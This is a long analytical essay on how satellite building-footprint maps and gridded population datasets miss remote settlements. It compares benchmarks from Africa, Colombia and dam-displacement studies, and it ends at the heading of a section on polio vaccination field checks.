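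Google's data also has gaps. It covers 58 million km², or 39 percent of the world's land, and excludes Siberia, Arctic Canada and Australia. The first version covered 64 percent of Africa, and Sirko and colleagues found few source images of large deserts and other areas they considered uninhabited. VIDA later added 11.6 million footprints in Morocco from a separate file that Google had made in response to an earthquake. Chamberlain, Darin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building footprint data for countries in Africa* that Microsoft's "global" release contained nothing for Cabo Verde as of January 2023. An area may be blank just because nobody processed it. DLR and MindEarth warn users of the Tracker not to read a zero as "not built".

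A map made from old pictures can cover a region and still show where people lived years ago. Google used the newest pictures it could get, particularly for populated areas, but says that some were several years old. Ecopia, a company that mapped buildings in 51 African countries and territories, used pictures from 2005 to 2020. It gave a date for each building, but Google and Microsoft did not in the versions that Chamberlain and colleagues compared.

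Cloud seems to matter less, as only 0.43 percent of pixels in Planet's mosaics for the third quarter of 2023 were cloudy, and 1.2 percent of tiles were more than a tenth covered by cloud. Remaining cloud and haze are most common in the tropics, on coasts and in mountains, so the worldwide average understates the problem there. Each mosaic also combines pictures from three months, which can hide a short-lived camp even when every pixel is clear.

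The training examples probably do more harm. Of the Munich team's 107 training areas, 92 were densely built cities. The other 15, which included forest, desert, mountain and ocean, served as examples of areas without buildings. The network was therefore trained on hardly any huts in forest. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not represent the world's terrain well, and they give this as one reason for deleting doubtful polygons afterwards.

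Google's examples covered more kinds of landscape, but its labelling instructions made labellers more likely to leave out small structures. Labellers had to ignore outbuildings such as grain stores, which can resemble small huts from above. They also had to tell round thatched roofs from trees by looking for paths, clearings and shadows. Sirko and colleagues found that labellers also missed single buildings in mostly empty pictures. Missing labels distort both training and testing. If the network gives an unlabelled hut a score of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3 per pixel, so training pushes the network towards giving similar huts lower scores.

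Glazer and colleagues gave more weight to areas with many buildings when they trained TEMPO. When they chose areas at random instead, the error on their validation set rose by 22 percent, so the weighting made sense for a map that mostly serves towns. They write that the method can miss "small, low-contrast, or isolated structures", so the map is more likely to leave out traditional housing.

A threshold discards possible buildings that get only moderate scores from the network. The Munich map leaves out a hut whose pixels score 0.45, just as it leaves out one whose pixels score 0.01. Google's higher cut-off of 0.65 removes more false finds and presumably more real huts. Sirko and colleagues say that users can raise it further to reach a chosen precision, "though with unknown effect on recall". Google also dropped some outlines when pictures of the same spot from different dates disagreed.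 This is a sensible way to remove rocks and shadows, but a hut that stood in one picture and not in the next would look like an error too.

TEMPO has a stricter test for how long a building must stand. Software compares four quarters and sets a cell to zero if at least three show no building, so a camp that stands for only one quarter is left off the map. If two quarters show a building and two do not, the building stays on the map only where the images are clear enough. New settlements that last do appear. For example, TEMPO detected the growth of Camp Métché in Chad, which dates from late 2023 and houses tens of thousands of refugees from Sudan. This is good evidence that TEMPO can detect large camps in open, dry country, but not that it can detect small ones.

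TEMPO also counts buildings in a cell only if their estimated density exceeds 2/255, which is about 11 m² of roof in a 1,414 m² cell. A 36 m² hut inside one cell exceeds this threshold, but if the hut is centred on the point where four cells meet, each cell contains only 9 m² of roof and the software treats all four as empty, even if the network estimates every cell perfectly.

Masks then remove detections by location. The Munich team's mask deletes huts in forest unless they stand close to land that WorldCover classes as built-up. The team applied it only to their own polygons, not to the 95 percent of the atlas that came from elsewhere. TEMPO has no forest mask, but it deletes everything above 5,100 metres and any buildings on permanent or seasonal water, which would include houseboats and some villages on stilts. Glazer and colleagues justify the height limit by noting that less than 0.004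 percent of people live above 5,000 metres. That share is negligible for most users of the map, but 0.004 percent of eight billion is 320,000 people.

Even merging sources can leave out remote buildings. In each area, the Munich team added only one source to the base map, chosen partly by how much building area it would add. If one source had a suburb missing from the base map and another had ten missing huts, the suburb would add far more building area, and the huts would be left out.

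Combining several maps helps less than it would if they were independent, because many share data. Google, Microsoft and OpenStreetMap supply most of the data in both Overture and the GlobalBuildingAtlas. TEMPO in turn uses Overture as an input, and its error more than tripled when Glazer and colleagues removed that input. If three maps each missed 20 percent of hamlets, together they would miss only 0.8 percent if their errors were independent, but 20 percent if they all copied the same source. The real figure must lie between the two, and I expect it to be closer to 20 percent for thatched huts, because the mapmakers share many difficulties as well as data.

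Many of these losses come from choices that a searcher with the original images could reverse by lowering the thresholds, removing the masks and training a network on huts in forest. If this produced one false find for every 100 km² of land, there would be about 1.5 million in total. Checking them at five seconds each would take roughly 2,100 hours, about one person's working year, provided that sharp pictures of those places already existed. The search would still miss huts under closed canopy and any that look like their surroundings at the resolution of the images.

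## Tests of the maps against hand-drawn buildings

Researchers measure how many buildings a map leaves out by having people outline every building they can see in a set of sharp images, then checking which of those buildings the map also contains. Two large tests of this kind appeared in 2026 and cover most of the maps described above. Their results depend a good deal on what the testers count as finding a building, which buildings they exclude and where their outlines come from.

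A person cannot outline a hut hidden by closed canopy or cloud, so the hut is missing from both the reference and the map and does not lower the map's recall. Every recall figure from these tests is therefore the share of buildings visible from above that the map found.

### What counts as finding a building

Balogun and colleagues compare two outlines by dividing the area the outlines share by the total area they cover. The result, called intersection over union, is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. In most of their test areas, the researchers count a building as found if this ratio is at least 0.5.

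The rule is much stricter for small buildings. If the map draws a square building with sides of *s* metres at the right size but *d* metres too far to one side, the ratio is (*s* − *d*) / (*s* + *d*), which reaches 0.5 only if *d* is no more than a third of *s*. A warehouse 30 metres wide can therefore be 10 metres out of place and still count, but a 6-metre hut has to be within 2 metres of its true position, or the test records both a miss and a false find. An error of 3 metres would hardly matter to someone searching for people, so low recall for small buildings is partly due to inaccurate outlines of buildings the map did find.

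The team also dropped every outline smaller than 20 m², because many shapes that small are drawing errors. A round hut five metres across covers 19.6 m², so it counts as neither a find nor a miss.

### Recall in 135 areas

Balogun and colleagues tested seven maps in 135 cities, communities and municipalities, many of them in poorer countries. Their reference outlines came from four sources:

- mapping campaigns by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, whose volunteers trace buildings for aid agencies
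- building inventories from projects that the World Bank supports
- SpaceNet 7, a public set of labelled satellite images, for which the team lowered the required ratio to 0.25
- University of Edinburgh outlines of informal settlements in Cape Town

Overture, the GlobalBuildingAtlas and 3D-GloBFP map building outlines. The 3D-GloBFP data date mainly from 2020. The other four maps are settlement layers, including Google's Open Buildings Temporal, which gives yearly estimates made from Sentinel-2 images. For the settlement layers, the team counted a grid cell as built on if it held at least 20 m² of building. The scores are medians across the areas each map covers.

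| Map | What the test compares | Precision | Recall | F1 | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overture | Outlines | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.786 | 135 |
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | Outlines | 0.533 | 0.721 | 0.564 | 135 |
| 3D-GloBFP | Outlines | 0.462 | 0.449 | 0.458 | 131 |
| Google Temporal | 10 m cells | 0.568 | 0.878 | 0.680 | 70 |
| World Settlement Footprint Tracker | 10 m cells | 0.485 | 0.796 | 0.568 | 134 |
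| Google Temporal | 100 m cells | 0.651 | 0.995 | 0.782 | 70 |
| TEMPO | 100 m cells | 0.703 | 0.995 | 0.821 | 134 |
| Global Human Settlement Layer | 100 m cells | 0.727 | 0.978 | 0.813 | 134 |
| World Settlement Footprint Tracker | 100 m cells | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.904 | 134 |

At 100 metres, all four layers marked at least 97 percent of the built-on cells in the median area. Nearly all their errors were empty cells marked as built on, which a searcher would accept more readily than missed buildings. Judging by the team's error figures, TEMPO typically marked about 17 of the 100 cells in a square kilometre wrongly as built on, and missed a built-on cell only about once in 700.

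This test is easy to do well on in towns, though. A map that marked every cell as built on would have a recall of 1, and where most cells contain buildings, its precision would also be fairly high. A town cell also usually holds many buildings, and the layer only has to detect some of them, so recall measured in towns does not apply to lone huts.

The four layers had their lowest F1 scores where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre, and their highest where there were more than 300. Lower precision alone could produce this pattern, even if the layers missed no scattered houses. Suppose a layer marks every built-on cell, so its recall is 1, but also wrongly marks ten empty cells in each square kilometre. Where 10 cells are built on, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Where 90 are built on, its precision is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.95. Balogun and colleagues break the results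 down by density only for F1, so they don't show whether recall also falls in sparse areas.

Some maps tended to miss smaller buildings. The median building that the GlobalBuildingAtlas missed covered 62.5 m², against 98.4 m² for those it found. For 3D-GloBFP the figures were 75 and 116 m². The small outlines on the maps were also unreliable. Between 71 and 81 percent of those measuring 20 to 40 m² had no match among the hand-drawn buildings. Some of these must be small buildings drawn a few metres out of place, and others may be real huts that the human mappers left out.

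Some of the error in a benchmark comes from buildings constructed or demolished after the reference images were taken. The team used the January 2026 edition of the Tracker for the main test. When they repeated the test with the edition closest in date to the reference images, F1 rose by 0.06 on average and by 0.35 in one area.

### Why Overture scores so well

Overture has the highest recall of the three maps of building outlines, at 0.926. However, both Overture and the reference include many outlines from OpenStreetMap, so in some areas the test partly compares OpenStreetMap's outlines with themselves. Balogun and colleagues warn that this may inflate the agreement.

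The fit of the outlines supports their warning. The median overlap between matching buildings in Overture and the reference was 0.965. By the formula above, shifting a 10-metre house by 18 centimetres would give the same overlap, and that shift is less than one pixel in the sharpest commercial satellite images. Two people who traced the house independently would rarely agree so closely. The GlobalBuildingAtlas had a median overlap of 0.625. Its base map in Africa and South America is Google's, so it has less in common with the reference there. Overture also scored lower against the SpaceNet 7 outlines than against the others, even though the matching rule was looser. However, SpaceNet 7's 4-metre images are much harder to trace accurately.

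OpenStreetMap did much worse in a test with newly drawn outlines. *Benchmarking Open-Access Building Footprints* (2026), by a team at Wuhan University and other Chinese institutions, compared 11 maps with 201,511 buildings that trained interpreters drew in ten cities, from Shanghai and Durban to Melbourne and St. Gallen. A match required an overlap of 0.30, and OpenStreetMap's median recall was 0.06. Volunteers have mapped some places almost completely and others hardly at all, and a benchmark built from their campaigns samples the places they mapped. Microsoft's map had a median recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.61. Google's had 0.59 and 0.32, but covered only two of the cities.

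These figures are low more because the maps merge adjoining buildings than because they miss settlements. If a map shows a row of ten touching houses of 60 m² each as one block of 600 m², the block's overlap with each house is 0.1, so the map scores ten misses although it covers every square metre of roof. When the Wuhan team counted area instead of separate buildings, recall rose from 0.51 to 0.65 for Microsoft, from 0.06 to 0.45 for OpenStreetMap, and from 0.09 to 0.63 for Mapbox, a commercial map. On average the maps showed 34 percent too few buildings but only 15 percent too little building area. Merging should be less of a problem in villages where each hut stands apart. This cannot be checked with the study's data, because the team drew buildings only in long-established built-up districts, and included small or partly hidden structures only when their outlines were clear.

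### Results by continent and in the countryside

Lahrichi and colleagues tested the maps against ORBITaL-Net, which has little data in common with the maps and covers far more open country. For this collection, 30 analysts outlined 1.49 million buildings by hand in satellite images with pixels about 45 centimetres wide. A second analyst reviewed the work and an expert then checked it. The collection has 128,000 small images, more than half of which contain no buildings. None of the images are from Europe.

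The team compared the building area in each grid cell with the area given by four maps. Their main score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the map's total squared error to that of a guess that gives every cell the average area. A perfect map scores 1, and a map only as accurate as the guess scores 0. The table uses cells about 77 metres wide and gives each map's error in total building area in brackets.

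| Where | TEMPO | GlobalBuildingAtlas | Overture | Global Human Settlement Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.76 (+14%) | 0.72 (+2%) | 0.62 (0%) | −0.37 (+131%) |
| Asia | 0.77 (−11%) | 0.70 (−21%) | 0.57 (−37%) | 0.59 (+10%) |
| North America | 0.90 (−3%) | 0.89 (−4%) | 0.88 (−5%) | 0.48 (+41%) |
| Oceania | 0.86 (−3%) | 0.81 (−5%) | 0.83 (−5%) | 0.42 (+20%) |
| South America | 0.89 (−8%) | 0.92 (+2%) | 0.85 (−13%) | 0.73 (+8%) |
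| Under 50 people per km² | 0.79 (−3%) | 0.68 (−12%) | 0.66 (−18%) | 0.36 (+37%) |
| 1,500 or more people per km² | 0.69 (−13%) | 0.64 (−14%) | 0.46 (−25%) | 0.41 (+15%) |

Lahrichi and colleagues conclude that all four maps are less accurate in Africa and Asia, but their figures support this for only three. The fourth, the Global Human Settlement Layer, did very badly in Africa, where the guess would have been more accurate, but it did better in Asia than in North America or Oceania.

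TEMPO, the GlobalBuildingAtlas and Overture all had a higher R² in the emptiest rural areas than in dense cities. Balogun and colleagues found low F1 scores in sparse areas, but the two results are compatible because R² and F1 measure different kinds of error. R² is calculated from squared errors, which gives the most weight to cells with a lot of building in them. Missing a lone 36 m² hut adds 1,296 to the total squared error, while underestimating a city block by 1,000 m² adds a million, about as much as missing 770 huts. The GlobalBuildingAtlas had the smallest average error of the four maps, at 51 m² per cell, which is still larger than the hut.

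The errors in total area are more informative about omissions. Overture showed 18 percent too little building area where fewer than 50 people lived per square kilometre. If the reference is right, Overture missed at least 18 percent of the building area there, because false outlines add area and can only offset omissions. TEMPO's shortfall was 3 percent, but it may have missed more than that, because its false finds may nearly cancel out its omissions.

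The hand-drawn reference has errors of its own. In pictures taken at an angle, analysts outlined walls as well as roofs, which makes the buildings too large and exaggerates the maps' shortfall. Clouds kept the analysts from labeling parts of some images, and the test treats the ground there as empty. The images date from 2010 to 2020, whereas the TEMPO map is from late 2023, so some of the map's surplus in Africa may be buildings put up after the images were taken.

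### Where the maps contradict each other

Researchers can compare maps with one another without hand-drawn outlines, so they can do it for whole countries, including remote areas that no benchmark covers. This comparison cannot show which map is right, but if one map shows a settlement and another shows nothing for kilometres around, at least one is wrong.

*Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* (Sekara, Martini and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's buildings with settlement layers from Meta and from GRID3, a programme that maps settlements and infrastructure. For each pair of maps, the paper calculated what share of the 100-metre cells marked as settled on at least one map were marked on both. This share averaged 43 percent across 42 African countries, ranging from 23 percent in Somalia to 62 percent in Lesotho. In the 37 countries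 with all three maps, 108 million cells were marked on at least one map, and only 24 percent of those were marked on all three.

The maps differ partly because they define settlements differently. GRID3 draws a line around a whole settlement, including the land between houses, so it always marks more cells. In Rwanda, the overlap was 0.57, and the highest possible value was 0.64 given how many cells each map marked, so the maps mostly showed settlements in the same places. In Madagascar, the overlap was 0.31 out of a possible 0.56, so the maps often showed settlements in different places.

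Sekara and colleagues also merged the cells into larger ones to test whether small shifts in position explained the disagreement. In Burundi, doubling the cell width raised the overlap from 0.45 to 0.64, as one would expect if the maps showed the same villages in slightly different positions. In Djibouti and Gabon, the overlap barely changed even with cells 3 kilometres wide, staying just below 0.4. A shift of a few metres cannot cause that, so one map must show buildings in many 3-kilometre squares that another leaves empty.

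Agreement was also much lower in poorer regions. In Mozambique, the overlap was 0.87 in the capital and 0.12 in Cabo Delgado, the country's poorest province. The published version of the study (2025) replaces GRID3 with Microsoft's map and covers 44 countries. The researchers again found that geography and economic conditions considerably affected agreement, though the pattern varied greatly between countries. According to Balogun and colleagues, Chamberlain and colleagues found similar overlaps, mostly between 0.40 and 0.60, among four maps of African buildings.

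An overlap can give a rough estimate of recall, but only under strong assumptions. If two maps have the same recall *r*, make no false finds and miss places independently, their overlap is *r* / (2 − *r*), so an overlap of 0.43 corresponds to a recall of 0.60. True recall is lower if the maps tend to miss the same places, as their shared data and methods suggest, and higher if they disagree because of false finds or different definitions. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding where maps are unreliable than for estimating how much they miss.

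### From houses to villages

A searcher needs to find only one house to locate a village. The GlobalBuildingAtlas's recall of 0.72 is a reasonable starting figure because it depends less on shared data than Overture's. With that recall, a map misses a lone house 28 percent of the time. If each house has an independent chance of appearing, the map misses all ten houses of a village with a probability of 0.28<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 in a million. Under that assumption, even a mediocre map would find nearly every village.

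In practice, however, misses are correlated. Neighbours usually roof their homes with the same material, and closed canopy, cloud or a missing picture can hide a whole village at once.

In each column of the table, the map finds 72 percent of all houses on average, but the houses it misses are distributed differently among the villages. In the middle column, it finds 94 percent of houses in the half of villages with metal roofs and 50 percent in the half with thatched roofs. In the last column, 5 percent of villages are completely hidden, and the map finds about 76 percent of the houses in the rest.

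| Houses in the village | Every miss independent | Half the villages thatched | 5% of villages hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 0.05% | 5.0% |

All three maps would get the same building recall in a benchmark, but the chance of missing a ten-house village differs by a factor of about 17,000 between the first and last columns. When thatched roofs are the reason houses are missed, a village with more houses is much more likely to be found, because each roof still has some chance of being detected. The number of houses makes no difference when the village is hidden.

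The figures in the table are invented, but real maps do omit whole settlements. Microsoft's map omits Mukuru, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, according to *Narrowing the gap for city building height predictions*. Google's map includes it, and OpenStreetMap has part of it. Mukuru is inside a capital city, so remoteness cannot explain the omission. Lahrichi and colleagues also show a built-up grid cell where the GlobalBuildingAtlas has no buildings, although Overture's outlines there closely match the hand-drawn ones.

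*Satellite-Based Human Settlement Datasets Inadequately Detect Refugee Settlements* (Van Den Hoek and Friedrich, 2021) provides a more systematic test. It examined 30 refugee settlements in Uganda and found that the World Settlement Footprint missed 8 of them entirely. Missing individual shelters independently of one another cannot explain this, because even a map with a 1% chance of detecting each shelter would miss all of a 1,000-shelter settlement only about once in 23,000 times. The edition in use then relied on images from 2014 and 2015, and Uganda opened several large settlements in 2016 and 2017, so old images probably account for part of the failure. A newer edition would correct that part but might still miss low shelters made of poles, mud and plastic sheeting.

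*High Resolution Population Maps for Low Income Nations* (2007) found the opposite for ordinary settlements. Researchers mapped East African settlements at a resolution of 30 metres and checked the results against an existing land-cover map. Their map marked at least part of every test settlement in Burundi and of 98.8 percent of those in Kenya, though it missed much of the area inside them. Village detection should work this way when nothing hides the whole village. But the test included only settlements large enough to appear on the land-cover map, so it left out the hamlets that are hardest to find.

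For finding survivors, the share of settlements that a map misses completely matters much more than building recall. In the pandemic scenario, a searcher could miss no more than about 0.6 percent of the survivors. Testing whether a map does better than that would require a random sample of remote settlements, located without satellite images. If the map showed all of about 480 such settlements, we could be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 0.6 percent. Balogun and colleagues used only 135 areas, which were not a random sample, because somebody already had a reason to map each one.

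## Tests of the maps against population counts

A gridded population map divides a country into small cells and estimates how many people live in each. Most of these maps combine census totals with a settlement layer or other satellite data that indicates where people live. Researchers can check the maps against independent counts of people in small places. A map may fail this check because the census missed people or because the map puts them in the wrong place. Both errors matter to health planners, but a wrong location matters far more to searchers than a wrong total.

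### How a census count becomes a map

Mapmakers usually have one census total for each district and must decide where in the district those people live. The Gridded Population of the World (GPW) spreads them evenly over the land. The European Commission's GHS-POP divides each of GPW's census totals among grid cells in proportion to the volume of the buildings in each cell, according to *The three-dimensional structure of population density in world cities* (2025). A cell with no buildings on the settlement layer gets no people.

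WorldPop, made at the University of Southampton, uses machine learning to predict population density from many kinds of data. The model is trained on averages over large districts, which Thomson, Leasure and colleagues (2022) identify as a main source of its errors in individual cells. One version can put people in any land cell, so a positive estimate does not mean that anyone has detected a building in that cell.

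Suppose a district of 500 km² has 10,000 people living in a town, a village and a hamlet, and each person has 50 m³ of building. The table shows how three maps would represent this district.

| Place | Real population | Spread evenly | Spread by building volume | By volume, hamlet missing from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town (5 km²) | 9,000 | 100 | 9,000 | 9,091 |
| Village (2 km²) | 900 | 40 | 900 | 909 |
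| Hamlet (1 km²) | 100 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Open country (492 km²) | 0 | 9,840 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the layer shows 495,000 m³ of building instead of 500,000, so the town gets 10,000 × 450,000 / 495,000 = 9,091 people. The map now places most of the hamlet's inhabitants in the town, which makes the town's count 1 percent too high. The district total is still correct. The even spread gives the hamlet 20 people, but it also gives every square kilometre of empty land 20 people, so it doesn't locate the hamlet either.

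An incomplete census does less harm to a search, because a settlement the census missed can still appear on the map. If enumerators never reached the hamlet but the layer shows its huts, the district total falls to 9,900 and the map gives the hamlet 99 people.

### Head counts from 307 dams

Before a large dam floods a valley, its builders normally survey the people who will have to move. In *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025) tested population maps against the resulting figures because these do not depend on a census. For each of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries, they laid the reservoir's outline over maps from five to nine years before the dam's completion and added up the people inside. For the Na Hang dam in Vietnam, which displaced 4,000 people and was completed in 2008, they used maps for 2000.

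The outlines were on average 18.8 percent too small, so the team multiplied each map's count by 1.23. They then calculated the bias:

- Bias = (people on the map − people reported) / people reported

Across all the reservoirs combined, WorldPop undercounted the reported population by 53 percent, GPW by 65 percent, GRUMP by 67 percent, LandScan by 68 percent and GHS-POP by 84 percent. GRUMP and LandScan are two older maps with cells about a kilometre wide. GHS-POP showed almost nobody in several reservoir valleys that had more than 1,000 inhabitants.

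These figures come from different sets of valleys. Only GHS-POP goes back far enough to cover all 307, while WorldPop's figure comes from 63. All five maps cover 33 of the valleys for the year 2000, and GHS-POP had the lowest count in each.

A few large reservoirs also account for most of the people counted. The supplement by Láng-Ritter and colleagues gives an average of 11,818 people per reservoir, or about 3.6 million in all, and one reservoir accounts for 900,000 of them. When the team left out the 203 Chinese reservoirs, WorldPop's bias worsened to −71 percent and GRUMP's shrank to −12 percent. The ranking of the maps is therefore unreliable, although all five still showed too few people.

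### Missing people or misplaced people

Some newspapers took the study to mean that the world has billions more people than previously thought. Koebe, Letouzé and colleagues (2026), in *Billions uncounted*, calculate that this reading would imply 1 to 2.6 billion uncounted people, and reject it. Their range is lower than the claim implies. If the official rural population of 3.24 billion were 53 percent too low, the true figure would be 6.9 billion, about 3.7 billion more. The study's sample of flooded valleys cannot support that figure.

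One of their criticisms concerns timing. At the Brombachsee reservoir in Germany, the project bought up the settlements soon after it began, almost 30 years before completion. A map from a few years before completion would correctly show few people there, but the dam authority would still report the former residents as resettled. Láng-Ritter and colleagues had repeated the test with maps from 10 to 14 years before completion. The results hardly changed except for LandScan, whose bias shrank to −42 percent. Timing therefore probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall, although even these earlier maps would be too late for a project as long as Brombachsee.

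Koebe and colleagues also object that percentages make small errors look large. Only about 13 people still lived at the site of another German reservoir, the Rothsee, so a map that shows seven is off by only about six people. This is a good objection to the study's figures for individual countries, many of which are based on one or two reservoirs. It hardly applies to the overall bias, because the study's team added up the people across reservoirs before calculating the percentage.

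They are right that China dominates the sample, with 203 of the 307 reservoirs and 25 of the 33 for the year 2000. They also take the change in bias from −80 percent in 2000 to −32 percent in 2010 as a sign that better settlement maps were solving the problem. However, only WorldPop showed that improvement, and only six reservoirs in the sample have 2010 as their reference year. The study has no data after 2010, so it cannot show how well maps based on the newest building footprints would do.

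The mapmakers raised a more damaging objection in *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Uhl, Thomson and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include WorldPop's director, Andrew Tatem, and people from the institutions behind GPW and GHS-POP. They have a stake in the result, but they also know how the maps work. Their models assume that lakes and rivers never change. If the water data show a reservoir that filled in 2008, a population map for 2000 may put nobody there, because the model treats the valley as water. The models also have no record of buildings that have since been demolished or flooded.

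The dam study therefore tested the maps in the places where maps of the past are most likely to fail. A village that is still standing does not have this problem, so −53 and −84 percent are not estimates of the error for remote villages today. The water data cannot explain all the errors, though. WorldPop put 71 percent too many people in the Vietnamese valley and almost four times the reported number in a valley in Ghana, so the model had evidently not treated those valleys as water.

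Uhl and colleagues also argue that the maps put most of the people in the wrong place rather than leaving them out. The measured bias then depends on where a tester draws the boundary. In the invented district, a boundary around the hamlet gives a bias of −100 percent, and a wider one that includes the town gives zero. According to WorldPop's summary of the reply, the differences between the maps largely disappear once the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs. This is evidence that the maps agree over a wider area, but weaker evidence that they are right, because they share census data and nobody counted the people in the extra five kilometres.

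The summary estimates that this kind of misplacement affects 1.2 to 1.9 percent of the world's rural population. With about 3.4 billion rural people, that is 41 to 65 million. The estimate covers only displacement by reservoirs, so it excludes hamlets that maps miss because of trees, thatch or coarse images.

Láng-Ritter and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to either reply as of October 2026. A reviewer had raised part of this criticism before publication, writing in the *Peer Review File* (2025) that the study could support conclusions about small settlements at reservoirs but not about rural areas as a whole. The team answered that the people in these settlements had no special connection with reservoirs and had lived on land that was later flooded. They added a statement that the sample is not statistically representative of the world's rural population, but kept the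 title and the general conclusion.

### Why misplacement matters more to a searcher

The two sides also disagree about the cause. Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspect incomplete censuses, because all five maps fell short despite using different methods. They note that Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population. Koebe and colleagues attribute more of the shortfall to poor settlement maps, which typically lead the population maps to place a small settlement's people in the nearest larger one.

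The evidence for misplacement is better. Even GPW, which uses no settlement layer, can undercount the people in a place when the census is correct. People in hilly country tend to live in the valleys, and an even spread moves many of them to the empty slopes, as it moved 80 of the hamlet's 100 people in the example. *Scaling and Population Loss in Mexican Urban Centres* (2025) also found misplacement where no dam was involved. Compared with census counts, GHS-POP put too many people in the centres of Mexican metropolitan areas and too few at the edges.

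Older settlement layers also performed very poorly in the countryside. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) describes a rural test area where an early version of the European Commission's layer had a recall of 0.04 and the Global Urban Footprint had 0.06, compared with 0.84 for a newer map. The GlobalBuildingAtlas team later used the Global Urban Footprint to choose where to look.

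If Koebe and colleagues are right, demographers can be reassured, because the people are still in the total. This would be a problem for anyone searching for settlements, because a population map adds no new locations to its settlement layer, and moving a hamlet's people to a town hides the hamlet's absence.

How much this would delay a search depends on the distance to the nearest mapped settlement. A circle with a radius of five kilometres covers 79 km² and fits inside one sharp picture 10 kilometres square, so a searcher who photographed the surroundings of every known settlement would see any hamlet in the open within that distance. If the nearest mapped settlement is 50 kilometres away, the circle covers about 7,900 km², a hundred times as much. The dam study provides little evidence about such remote places. Its median reservoir site had 220 people per square kilometre, so most of the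 valleys were well settled before they were flooded.

### Testing settlement maps against Colombia's census

Colombia's 2018 census made a better test possible because the census teams recorded what share of the population they had reached in each small area, and the counts and most of the satellite images were only a few years apart. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2025), in *How Accurate Are High Resolution Settlement Maps at Predicting Population Counts*, used the 319,837 areas where coverage was at least 95 percent. They gave a model the true counts for 1,000 of these areas, along with a settlement map and other data such as night lights and travel speed. The model then predicted the population of the other areas. They repeated this with different samples, models and settlement maps.

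Some census areas had no settlement on the map. The table shows the share of such areas in the most remote and the most urban of four settlement types.

| Settlement map | Most remote areas left blank | Most urban areas left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Global Human Settlement Layer | 11% | 0% |
| Dynamic World (Google's land-cover map) | 13% | 4% |
| Microsoft footprints | 15% | 1% |
| World Settlement Footprint | 18% | 1% |
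| Google Open Buildings | 24% | 5% |

This is close to the share of inhabited places that a map misses completely, which tests against hand-drawn buildings could not measure. Even the best map left far more than 0.6 percent of the remote areas blank. A searcher who combined all five maps would miss at most 11 percent of the areas, and probably fewer, since one map can fill another's gaps.

The percentages are shares of areas, not of people. A blank area may have had few inhabitants, so the share of people missed could be lower than the table suggests. The share of hamlets missed could be higher, because one detected roof is enough for an area to count as found, even if the map misses every other hamlet in it.

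Google's map left the most inhabited areas blank, even though its 50-centimetre pixels are much finer than the 10-metre pixels of the Global Human Settlement Layer, which left the fewest. Google discards uncertain detections, which may explain part of the difference. The Settlement Layer marks more land as built on, and some of its false detections may fall in inhabited areas by chance. Darin and colleagues suggest that thick forest and unconventional housing make buildings harder to detect in the Amazon and on the Pacific coast. They add that Microsoft may never have processed some areas.

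The population predictions were worst in the same regions. The best combination used Google's building data and a statistical model that the team calibrated with building counts made on the ground. Its median error was 32 percent for whole municipalities and 148 percent for single census areas. For groups of census areas, its error ranged from 17 percent on parts of the Caribbean coast to 100 percent in the emptiest parts of the Pacific coast, which is the error a map showing no people would have.

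In the Amazon, the ordinary machine-learning model predicted 36 percent too few people in the median municipality. Calibration reduced this to 17 percent. The calibrated model works roughly like this:

- People in an area = people per building × estimated number of buildings
- Estimated number of buildings = a figure based on the settled area that the map shows, corrected with counts from the sample

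If the map shows too few roofs, the correction raises the population estimate wherever the map shows any, but the team counted the prediction as zero where it shows none. Calibration can therefore correct a municipality's total by adding people to villages already on the map, without finding the hamlets the map missed.

The team also compared accessible areas with hard-to-reach ones, where average census coverage for the municipality and settlement type was below 69 percent. The average error was 91 percent in hard-to-reach areas and 56 percent in accessible ones. Both figures may understate the maps' errors because they come from individual areas that the census had covered almost completely. The test could not include places that enumerators never reached.

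### Asking people where their neighbours live

Colombia's statistics office had prepared for those places by holding workshops with people who knew them. *Social cartography and satellite-derived building coverage for post-census population estimates* (Sanchez-Cespedes, Leasure and colleagues, 2023) describes 90 workshops held between 2011 and 2014, 66 with Indigenous communities and 24 with Afro-Colombian ones. The communities' own organisations chose the participants, who worked in small groups to mark settlements on maps and agree on how many dwellings, families and people each one had. The workshops, whose results the office updated in 2016 and 2017, located 12,067 communities.

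Census teams then travelled along rivers, bridleways and logging roads to count the inhabitants. Of the 1,302 census areas on these routes, they covered 508 almost fully and 628 in part, and did not visit the other 166. To fill the gaps, the researchers trained models on 489 of the well-covered areas. The basic model used data such as school locations, elevation and distance from towns. Other versions added satellite data on building coverage, the workshop estimates, or both. The table shows how much of the variation between areas each model explained when tested on areas excluded from its training.

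| Information added to the basic model | Population | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 51.4% |
| Satellite data | 56.8% | 53.4% |
| Workshop estimates | 66.2% | 64.1% |
| Both | 67.9% | 65.1% |

For population, the satellite data improved the basic model by 2.5 points and the workshops improved it by 11.9. Once the model included the workshop estimates, satellite data added only 1.7 points. The workshop model also had the least bias, although its errors varied more from place to place. The comparison somewhat understates what satellite data can contribute, because Sanchez-Cespedes and colleagues used a layer with 90-metre cells that does not show individual buildings. They expect that detailed building footprints would have reduced the uncertainty.

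A searcher with access to government records could use them alongside images. A list of 12,067 communities could include villages that every settlement map misses. But it includes only communities whose neighbours or representatives were willing to tell the state about them, and it records only where they lived at the time. Groups that avoid outsiders do not send representatives to workshops, so they would be listed only if their neighbours reported them.

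## Field checks by polio vaccination campaigns in Nigeria and Pakistan

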